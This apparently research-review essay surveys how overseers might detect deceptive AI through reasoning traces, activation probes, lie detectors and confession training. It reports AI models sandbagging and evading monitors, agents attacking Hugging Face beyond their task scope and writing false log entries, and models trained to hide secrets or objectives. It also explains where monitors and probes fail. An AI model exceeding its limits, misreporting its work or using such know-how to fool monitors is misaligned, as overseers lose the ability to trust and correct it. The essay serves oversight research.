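Monitoring a model's actions helps least when the model sandbags, or fails on purpose, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. OpenAI therefore considers a model's written reasoning especially useful for detecting sandbagging. But when researchers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it.

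A model still seems to need to write out its reasoning to make a long plan. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated writing, so it can most easily hide deceptions that take little written reasoning. But more deceptions now meet that condition, because Astra can work out more in its activations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the system card describes some cases in which just knowing about a monitor led Astra to try to evade it.

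A model that can control its trace may still write candidly. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity tests and examined a group of runs especially likely to tempt it beyond the permitted targets. In every one, Astra discussed in its trace what it had permission to do, but often went on to attack targets outside those limits.

### Traces that don't reveal the decision

Even a model that cannot control its reasoning trace can write one that gives an overseer little information. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a reader could predict a model's choice from its reasoning in dilemmas where honesty had a downside. They took traces from Gemma 27B, half ending in a recommendation to be honest and half in a recommendation to deceive, and cut off any trace that revealed the decision just before that point. Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, then read the remaining text,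 which averaged nearly 1,000 words, and predicted the recommendation. The researchers used three versions of the prompt.

The predictions were right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty, but only about 53% of those that ended in deception. Yuan and colleagues found that many traces read like balanced surveys of the arguments for each option, so a decision to deceive could come as a surprise. Yet the model gave its eventual choice a probability above 90%, so it wasn't undecided.

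The traces reveal more than the paper suggests when it describes the 53% as no better than chance. If Gemini had been guessing, it would have predicted deception about as often for honest endings as for deceptive ones. Instead, it predicted deception for about 3% of the honest endings and 53% of the deceptive ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its predictions of deception would be right, but only about 67% of its predictions of honesty. An overseer using a model with this accuracy would miss nearly half of the deceptive choices but could take its warnings seriously.

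How seriously to take a warning depends on how common deception is. If only one trace in twenty ended in deception, about half of the warnings would be false alarms. The reader also had a harder task than a real overseer would, because an overseer could read the sentences that the researchers removed.

Gemma was only recommending what someone in a dilemma should do, so it had no lie to keep out of its reasoning, and these traces are not evidence of successful concealment. The researchers, not the model, had labelled one option deceptive. This result and the team's finding that deceptive choices are less stable than honest ones may not apply to a model protecting its own lie.

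Yuan and colleagues think the content of the reasoning only partly explains why models became more honest after reasoning. The dilemmas in which reasoning turned a deceptive choice into an honest one also differed between models, overlapping by only 17% on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the change depends more on each model's internal workings than on the dilemma. If so, some of what determines whether a model is honest may never appear in its written reasoning, even if the model has little control over what it writes there.

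Low controllability suggests that a model would struggle to remove incriminating reasoning that it needs to write, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will write down its reasons. OpenAI also warns that directly rewarding certain reasoning traces in training could make them less informative.

### What agents wrote during an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines roughly 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw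 reasoning. Unlike the models in CoT-Control, these agents had strayed from their task without being instructed to.

The agents' reasoning often described their conduct accurately. Many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its own task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

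The agents were less honest in the records they left for others. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the log of their actions to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with that log, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all the false entries METR found were small tests. One agent noted in its reasoning, next to a false entry, that the fake had worked. Some agents also attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face.

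An overseer could therefore have compared the log with the reasoning and found contradictions, as with models that admit in their reasoning what they deny in their answers. The agents had a reason to deceive the scorer, but they didn't make their reasoning match the false log. METR found that they seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it. One agent wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts.

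METR isn't sure why the agents ignored this risk. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning traces, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't read them. If that is the reason, we can learn little from the incident about how hard it would have been for the agents to keep their reasoning consistent with the log, because they didn't try. They might have written something else if they had expected someone to read their reasoning.

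The traces also revealed omissions. METR's search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on but did not. One thought about reporting exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its task. Someone who saw only that agent's actions would have found no false statement and no sign that it had considered reporting the credentials.

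Agents often wrote about getting around automated security checks, but METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. Perhaps few agents intended to hide from people, or perhaps some did but didn't write it down. METR may also have missed some examples. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what it could by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent was plainly deceptive, giving a malicious submission an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't point this out. METR saw no specific instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model.

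## What internal states add

GPT-6 Astra could name the "masked man on the white horse" after writing only about sunlight on a desk, so the name must have been in its activations. If a model plans a deception without writing it down, an overseer would also have to look for evidence in the model's activations.

Activations might be the hardest layer to keep consistent with a lie, because a model that acts on a truth it denies has to represent that truth somewhere. The maths model, for example, has to work out the right answer to avoid it reliably. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) points out that, to fool a monitor on its activations, a model would have to control what they encode. Training gives a model little practice at this. It rewards output, so a model can learn to make its text look a certain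 way, but it normally changes activations only to improve that output.

However, the model has to represent the truth internally only while it is using it. The maths model needs to represent the correct answer, six, when it chooses seven. When the developer later asks whether it did its best, it may need only a learned tendency to say yes. A probe of its internal states during that reply could then find nothing, even if "six" was plainly detectable during question 7.

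### From a stored truth to a contradiction

Finding "six" in the activations wouldn't by itself contradict the answer "seven". An honest model might consider six before settling on seven. A model marking a pupil's work has to represent both the pupil's answer and its own, and a model asked "is it six or seven?" will represent both numbers because it has read them. The overseer therefore has to find the truth among everything else the model is computing, then show that the model held it to be true and wasn't just processing a number someone had mentioned. This is difficult even if we set aside doubts about what counts as a belief in a neural network.

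Goals raise the same problem, because any model that answers a question about its release will represent the idea of release, whether or not it wants to be released.

Most researchers who build lie detectors look for a general difference between a model's activations when it lies and when it is honest, rather than for a particular truth. They can use this difference without knowing what the model is hiding. Such a detector can suggest that "I did my best" is a lie, but it can't show that the model knew the answer was six.

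### How a probe is trained and used

To train a probe, researchers need examples of lies and honest statements from the model they want to check. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions and told them to argue for a given answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Another model checked that the arguments followed the instructions. The researchers then ran each argument through the model that had written it and recorded the activations at the last token, at one stage of processing. Each argument became a long list of numbers, $h$, labelled "deceptive" or "honest".

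A linear probe gives each number in the list a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$s = w\cdot h + b,\qquad p(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the deceptive examples tend to get high probabilities and the honest ones low probabilities. Suppose each example had only two activations, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. An example with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, a probability of about 82%. One with activations of 0.5 and 1 would score −1, a probability of about 27%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an example lies along it.

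The researchers then test the probe on examples it hasn't seen. Boxo and colleagues found that their probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The probes were 70–80% accurate on larger models and more than 90% accurate on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Probes on the earliest stages of processing were close to chance, and accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network.

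The same team also tested whether deception corresponds to a single direction. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. They found about 20 usable directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A model that suppressed one of these directions might therefore still show many others. But arguments for wrong answers could differ from arguments for right ones in many ways unrelated to deceit, and Boxo and colleagues accept that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not produce true deception.

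An overseer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a new response. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary, honest responses and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it.

### A corrected result

The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe how it works. Its training data pair statements of fact with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe on the five tokens before the cut, presumably so that it would learn from the model's preparation to deceive rather than from a falsehood already in the text. The probe scores a new response by averaging its scores for all the tokens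 outside the reasoning trace.

The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. A 1% false alarm rate should mean that one honest response in 100 has an average token score above the threshold. The code instead set the threshold so that one token in 100, pooled across all honest responses, scored above it. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

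Suppose the pool combines tokens from 980 honest responses of 200 tokens each, which score low throughout, and 20 honest responses of 10 tokens each, which score high throughout. The high-scoring tokens make up about 0.1% of the pool, so the threshold falls among the low scores. The probe then flags all 20 short responses, a false-alarm rate of at least 2%. In the real case, the corrected threshold caught fewer lies, so the original must have been too low and produced a false-alarm rate above 1%.

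Catching 73% of lies is still far better than chance, but when lies are rare, most warnings will be false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, about 7% of the corrected probe's warnings would be right, and catching 96% of lies would raise that to only about 9%.

### When the kind of lie changes

A probe trained on some lies may not recognise others. Kretschmar and colleagues tested this in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection that includes lies models were told to tell and lies they were trained to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, the paper found that the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the classifier that uses unrelated yes-or-no questions both had accuracy close to chance in many settings.

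Some of these failures may come from mistakes in the benchmark. In one part of *Liars' Bench*, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. If a model answers correctly when a question looks harmless but wrongly when it looks harmful, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the checker was right, many of the answers labelled as lies weren't lies, and a perfect lie detector would lose points for not flagging them.

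Cooney and colleagues also found that the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues became much less accurate when they changed only the kind of lie. Its balanced accuracy was 95% when they told Qwen 3.5 27B to give false answers to trivia questions for various reasons, but 50%, which is chance, when they told the same model to hide that it knew the user's gender. The probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" still reached 85% on the gender task. The first probe was trained on unfinished statements of fact, so it may be poorly suited to denials of knowledge, while a direct question puts the model in a similar position whatever it has lied about.

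On lies about trivia, the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tended to be more accurate on more capable models. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 64% to 95% across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. This is some evidence that stronger models are not automatically harder to read, but the researchers had asked the models to lie, and probes do much worse on models trained to lie.

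A probe can also do worse than chance. EleutherAI, an AI research group, entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026 and tested its detectors on 28 sets of examples, including factual lies, denials of knowledge, sandbagging and concealment by AI agents. Each of the five linear probes it tested did well on some sets, but on at least one set gave honest responses higher deception scores than lies. This could happen if, for instance, the lies in a probe's training data were shorter than the honest answers. The probe might learn to treat brevity as a sign of lying, then flag honest answers in a setting where the lies are long. An overseer could reverse the scores, but would need to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

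### What internal access adds to reading the text

The competition also gives a rough idea of how much more an overseer can learn with internal access than from text alone. EleutherAI's text-only detector used a small trusted model as a judge, which answered the question itself, listed the factual claims in the suspect model's reply and then decided whether the reply was deceptive. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.926. When the team added information from inside the suspect model, the average rose only to 0.945.

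Activations contributed only part of even this small gain. For every response, the detector showed the suspect model its own conversation as if it were another model's, asked whether the final reply was honest, and measured how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. The detector used an activation probe only if the conversation involved software tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

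The judge did so well partly because it knew much of what the suspect knew. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI gave judges 120 trivia questions, each followed by the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." In earlier tests, the suspect model had reliably answered half of the questions correctly and had always failed the other half. Although the replies were identical, three judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Further tests suggested that they were using their own knowledge to guess what the suspect knew.

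A judge can use the same method to suspect that the maths model knows how many primes lie between 10 and 30, but it can't look up whether a model wants to be released. The competition mostly involved claims that another model could check, so it may understate how much activations could help in detecting hidden goals, where a reader has much less evidence in the text. EleutherAI itself doubts that anyone can solve lie detection robustly without looking inside the model.

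### Truths, lies and concealed lies

If a lying model has to keep both the truth and its false story in play, its activations might be more complicated than an honest model's. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this idea on small models. For each response, Nyoma arranged the activations in a table with one row per token, then used a standard mathematical method to break the table down into patterns. Each pattern has a strength $\sigma_i$, with the strongest first. The measure, called residual rank, is the share of the total strength that lies outside the eight strongest patterns:

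$$RR = 1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i}.$$

The value is low when a few patterns account for most of the activity and rises as the activity becomes more varied.

A wrong answer might look different inside a model simply because it is wrong, so Nyoma compared two versions of GPT-2, an old and very small language model. The first had learned to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared before the question and correctly otherwise. The second had learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, the residual rank was 0.165 in the first version and 0.077 in the second. The first version's residual rank was 0.076 when it answered correctly.

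Nyoma then told three more recent models to stay in character in a story where the correct answer was wrong. The test included only facts that a model knew and lied about when told to: 18 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 for Phi-3-mini. In every case, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question.

In a bluffing game, the models could make up their own lies. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11, and every lie scored higher than the truthful answer the model gave when helping a teammate. Nyoma also told the models to make their lies sound natural so that the user would never suspect anything. These concealed lies scored higher still on average, as one would expect if hiding a lie took internal work beyond telling it.

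However, Nyoma warns that the instruction to conceal the lie also made the prompt longer, and residual rank can rise with length. *Rift* therefore claims only that the concealed lies were just as easy to detect, not that concealment caused the increase in rank.

Nyoma controlled for length in the role-playing test, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 20 facts about geography. Repeating the word "Note:" before the honest prompts until they were as long as the deceptive ones raised their average residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179. The deceptive prompts averaged 0.238 and still scored higher on all 20 facts, so length explained about a quarter of the original gap. But residual rank measures variety, and repeating one word adds little variety, whereas instructions for a story add both variety and length. Part of the remaining gap could therefore come from the content of the instructions.

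The GPT-2 comparison has a similar weakness, because only the deceptive prompts contained the trigger. A table with eight rows or fewer can't have more than eight patterns, so its residual rank is zero. When prompts are only slightly longer than eight tokens, the trigger's few extra tokens could change the result considerably.

Another of Nyoma's experiments suggests that the difference in activations between lies and truths may partly reflect the role-play. Nyoma calculated the average difference between lies and honest answers, then added it to the model's activations while it was answering honestly. None of eight attempts produced a plausible false answer. At high strengths, the model wrote something like fiction, replacing Mercury with "Harmony". Subtracting the difference while the model was lying never made it answer truthfully either. The activations clearly differed between lies and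 honest answers, but the difference Nyoma measured doesn't seem to be what makes the model lie.

*Rift* is weak evidence that lying leaves a distinct internal sign, and weaker evidence that concealment makes the sign stronger. Nyoma tested models with at most 7 billion parameters and didn't test whether a model could learn through training to keep its residual rank low.

### Whether models can control their activations

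In neurofeedback, a person can learn to change some of their own brain activity by watching a score computed from it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the technique to AI in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They showed each model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along a chosen direction. Without explaining what the labels meant, they then asked the model to produce the activations that went with one of them.

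The models could do this fairly well when they wrote a new sentence. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, so that the model could change only how it processed the words. Models had more control over directions with a clear meaning, such as whether the behaviour was moral, and over directions along which their activations varied most. Larger models generally had more control, but the directions a model could control made up only a small part of its activation space.

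Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed without any access to its activations, by noticing what kind of sentence received each label and writing another like it. Baldelli and colleagues report that models showed no reliable control over their activations when the examples were removed and the models had to repeat a fixed sentence.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested the two explanations against each other. A model wrote sentences over 20 turns and, after each one, saw a score based on its own activations. Nearly all ordinary sentences score within a 100-point range. One model moved its score 24 points in the direction it was told to, and another moved it 11. But skilled writers moved the score about as much when it came from a different model's activations, so they could have learned which sentences worked just by watching the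 scores.

When the team fixed the sentence, seven of the ten models showed no control over their scores. The other three could separate their "raise" and "lower" scores by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points. The team also told eight models to raise or lower a safety monitor's score on sentences it would flag, such as a false statement for a monitor that detects falsehoods. Averaged over six monitors, none of the models lowered the score as instructed. In three models, the instruction to lower it tended to raise it, mostly when the instructions named the concept the monitor looks for, perhaps because naming the concept made the model represent it more strongly. Letting the models reason first gave them no lasting control.

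These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so a much larger one might control its activations better, especially since control over the reasoning trace rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra. Models can also learn to evade activation detectors if developers train them against those detectors. Without such training, the models tested so far have far less control over their activations than over their text.

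A deceptive model may not need that control if the monitor is unreliable. In the same experiments, monitor scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points as the conversation grew longer, even when the feedback was random. A threshold that works at the start of a conversation could therefore miss lies or flag honest statements later, without any effort by the model. Even activations that are very hard to falsify can make lying only slightly harder, because the liar has to match an honest model only in what the overseer can read.

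### Reading what a model doesn't write

Models seem able to bring a thought to mind without writing about it. According to Baldelli and colleagues' summary, Jack Lindsey found in his 2025 work on introspective awareness that a model could shift its activations towards a concept. They also describe a 2026 study in which Kowalski and colleagues told models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a named concept. Almost every model made the concept easier to detect when told to think about it. When models were told not to, the concept went back to being about as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it.

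A deceptive model would benefit from removing its secret from its activations, since an honest model's activations wouldn't contain the secret at all. A model that is copying a sentence can drop a forbidden concept without affecting the copying, because the task doesn't require the concept. But a model that is avoiding the answer "six" to a maths problem has to represent the number to avoid giving it, so it can't suppress "six" until it has finished using it.

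*Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, published by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, suggests where an overseer might look. Baldelli and colleagues report that it identifies a small set of representations that a model uses to reason and could put into words. In one test, a model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage, and the correct number appeared in its activations. An overseer who could read these representations might find "six" in the maths model's activations while it wrote "seven", which would be much more informative than a general deception score. The overseer would still have to show that the model took six to be the answer.

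However, Gurnee and colleagues also found that models can change these representations when told to. Ji-An and colleagues found that models have most control over directions with a clear meaning. Together, these findings suggest that the activations easiest for an overseer to interpret may also be the easiest for a model to falsify. Ji-An and colleagues recommend that overseers monitor directions that models control less well. Those directions are harder to interpret, so an overseer who monitors them may get a more trustworthy signal but find it harder to tell what the model was hiding.

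## Whether concealment in one layer spreads to the others

So far, models have shown much less control over their activations than over their text. But a deceptive model might not have to control each layer separately. The same weights produce its answers, its reasoning trace and its activations, so training that teaches it to deny a secret in its answers could also make its trace reveal less and its activations look more honest.

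If concealment spreads like this, a model that learns to get past one check also becomes somewhat harder to catch with the others, without further training, as the single-policy view predicts. If it doesn't, the layers will keep contradicting one another until further training makes each one consistent with the lie. To test this, researchers would have to train a model to deny something in its answers, without training its reasoning, and then examine whether its other layers conceal it too. Most existing experiments differ from this design in ways that limit what we can learn from them.

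### Thirteen models with a split built in

Cooney and colleagues wanted models that were unmistakably lying. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. The models may have only learned a reflex. The creators of one family had already said that their models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging.

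The team therefore built 13 models of its own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some keep a secret about the user's gender or fail maths questions in English, as described earlier. Others invent citations when they answer questions about AI safety, promote themselves over rival models, dodge requests that might harm animals, or only praise people who seem to work at Anthropic.

To train each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour. They had the original Qwen follow these instructions while answering about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the transcripts to fit the behaviour better. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained Qwen on the transcripts, including the reasoning.

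The instructions required the models' reasoning to contradict their answers. For the gender secret, the model had to reason explicitly that it knew the user's gender and then deny it in its answer, even under pressure. The Maths Sandbagger had to work out the most plausible mistake in its reasoning and slip it into the answer without comment. It was also supposed to admit the behaviour to anyone who asked about it in Spanish, because that person could be trusted. The models therefore learned to be candid in their traces while learning to deny things in their answers, so they can't show what happens to a trace when training shapes only the answers.

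To show that the models were lying, the researchers needed the models to reveal their actual beliefs somewhere. They chose the reasoning trace, and discarded any response whose trace gave no clear sign of the belief. But the training had also taught the models what to write in the trace, so the traces alone were weak evidence of what the models believed.

The team also set new tasks in which the secret mattered but nobody mentioned it. For example, a model that takes the user for a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. The gender models acted on their secret belief in 60% of these tasks when built on the older Qwen and 78% when built on the newer one. Even a fully convinced model wouldn't reach 100%, because it could complete some tasks acceptably without using the belief.

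### What the detectors missed

Cooney and colleagues tried four lie detectors on these models. One was a judge based on GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript, including the reasoning trace. The others didn't read the trace. They were the probe trained on unfinished statements of fact, the probe that measures activations at the reply to "did you lie?", and the classifier that asks unrelated yes-or-no questions. All three did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie about trivia:

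| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, told to lie | Median balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on unfinished facts | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the usual thresholds, which are set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If the probe trained on unfinished facts also flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test, a balanced accuracy of 52% would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but most didn't score high enough to cross a threshold set on other material.

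The judge that read the trace scored 82%, but the researchers had given it an advantage by keeping only lies whose traces revealed the belief, which is what the judge looks for. This excluded any case in which a model also hid its secret in its trace. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this selection explains part of the judge's lead. The judge also depends heavily on having a trace to read. Four models that write no separate trace were told to lie about trivia, and the judge scored only 52–60% on them. It scored 95% and 97% on the two original Qwen models, which do write one.

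The best evidence in this study that concealment spreads comes from the probe on the reply to "did you lie?". It worked well when the researchers only told Qwen 3.5 27B to hide the user's gender, but it did worse on the models they had trained to hide it. Cooney and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, since the behaviour was the same. Nobody had trained the models against a probe, so training on text alone seems to have changed their activations in a way that made the lies harder to detect.

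This doesn't necessarily mean that the models hid the truth better. In the responses that the researchers kept, the models had just stated the truth in their reasoning trace, so it was still in their context when they answered. The training also presented denial as a policy to follow. The models may have come to treat denial as the expected reply, and their activations may as a result have lacked whatever usually distinguishes a lie from an honest answer.

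### Secrets that came out another way

Other researchers have trained models to conceal something in their answers without teaching them to admit it in a trace. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some models to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another model followed an extra instruction encoded in its prompt, and others tailored their advice to the user's gender. All of them learned to deny their secrets when asked directly.

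A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The two most successful methods needed no access to activations. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the secret-keeping model's reply. In the other, they had it continue the user's side of the conversation. Both methods worked more than 90% of the time for the gender secret and the encoded instruction. The secret word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

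These models had learned to withhold a secret when writing as the assistant, but with the same weights they revealed it when writing as the user. In this case, concealment didn't spread even from one kind of text to another.

Information from the models' internal states also helped the auditor, but less, because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. In an earlier draft of the paper, internal methods seemed unrealistically effective on the secret-word models because narrow training had biased the activations towards the secret. To prevent this, the researchers added ten unrelated conversations for every example that taught the secret.

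It isn't clear how firmly these models held the beliefs they denied. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, the version trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to hide something closer to a goal. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also exploited biases outside that set, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate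 habits.

Anthropic also trained the model to hide this aim, for instance by giving a false explanation for the chocolate. The model still revealed knowledge of its aim when someone started its reply for it or when it wrote as someone other than the assistant, the same two weaknesses that Cywiński and colleagues found. After Wang and colleagues gave it more training in general honesty, it sometimes listed its biases, including the one about chocolate, but its honesty rate on questions about its goals was still only 36%.

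Some of the remaining answers may not have been lies. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have a similar hidden objective. It said that it had a hidden objective, denied having a secret one, and falsely claimed that it wanted to take over the world. Llama without this training also said it had a hidden objective. A model that reports its own aims so unreliably could contradict itself without concealing anything.

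Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would keep up their lies in a new conversation. They tested three models trained to lie or conceal something, and ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 in two settings where it gave dishonest answers. In a separate conversation, they quoted each model's statements back to it and asked if anything in them was false. The AUROC for detecting lies this way averaged 0.82, so the models often flagged their own lies. GPT-3.5 and o1, by contrast, had usually stood by theirs when questioned in the same conversation. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that lies don't automatically stay consistent across many contexts, though they say they made little effort to train a model to defend its lies everywhere.

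### Spread through shared weights

None of this rules out spread from answers to reasoning. Training pressure on a model's answers alone can alter what its reasoning trace reveals.

One of Wang and colleagues' results may show concealment spreading from a model's answers to its reasoning. They mostly tested their models without written reasoning, but in three of the five settings they also let the model reason and showed the trace to a judge. For a model trained to deny that it followed an encrypted instruction, this raised the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.84. A trace as candid as those of Cooney and colleagues' models should have helped much more. The training to deny may have made the trace less candid too. Or denial may have been so easy for the model that it didn't need to reason about it, in which case the trace would contain little evidence of the lie even if concealment hadn't spread.

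Honesty can also spread. Wang and colleagues tried to give models an always-honest mode separate from the ordinary assistant, but the separation was incomplete. The models still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training them to be honest there also made the ordinary assistant more honest.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found a larger effect from very simple training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In every example, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. After this training, the researchers gave the model long tasks with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. One objective was to book flights only on American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. Another was to share the user's location with an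 outside email address.

Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it almost never confessed to one it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. They also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second objective, but in three of the four tasks they recovered just as many details.

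However, after the training, the model still carried out its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. Honesty about factual errors had spread to honesty about objectives, but not to the model's actions. If concealment spreads the same way, a model that learns to deny one thing may readily deny others while its reasoning and internal states change little.

### Rewarding a separate confession

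OpenAI has tried to create a self-report that is honest even when the rest of the model's output isn't. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it can therefore receive both rewards.

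The method relies on the assumption that admitting a violation is easier than covering it up. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain it with a difficult programming task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. Training will favour the trick. When the model confesses, it faces a different choice. If $p$ is the chance that the judge accepts a truthful admission and $q$ is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more on average when

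$$p > q.$$

Even if a false denial works half the time, honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts truthful admissions more than half the time. This is plausible when the model has cheated deliberately, because it can point to the trick, and more blatant cheating is easier to prove.

The assumption is less likely to hold for subtle violations. If the judge can't find the flaw in an answer, it can't easily disprove "I followed the instructions" either, so $q$ may be as high as $p$. In that case, a model that can predict which denials the judge will accept gains little from honesty. Letting the judge consult another layer could lower $q$, but only if that layer contained evidence of the violation.

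OpenAI tested confessions in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it broke its instructions half the time, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI reports that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

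In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge that was bad at counting to train both a model's answers and its confessions. The model was asked to write sentences of particular lengths. It learned to put false word counts after them, and the judge increasingly failed to notice that the lengths were wrong. But the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

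Training therefore pushed the same weights toward deception in one output and honesty in another. This shows that concealment doesn't have to spread when each output has its own reward. Wang and colleagues were less successful at separating an honest mode from a dishonest one, even when they trained the ordinary assistant to lie. This may be because they trained their models on written examples, while OpenAI rewarded its model for accurate reports on its own answers.

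Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training generally made it more likely to admit that it had failed to comply, but results on sandbagging seemed to get worse. The sandbagging test resembled the maths example, because the model had learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so in order to be deployed. The developer in that example would learn that the answer to question 7 was wrong, but not that the model wanted to be released.

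Confessions can't simply replace reasoning traces. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to monitors that had to detect, for example, whether a hint had influenced an answer. The monitors often did worse with confessions than with traces, though confessions helped in some cases. A confession also has a fixed structure, so it may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

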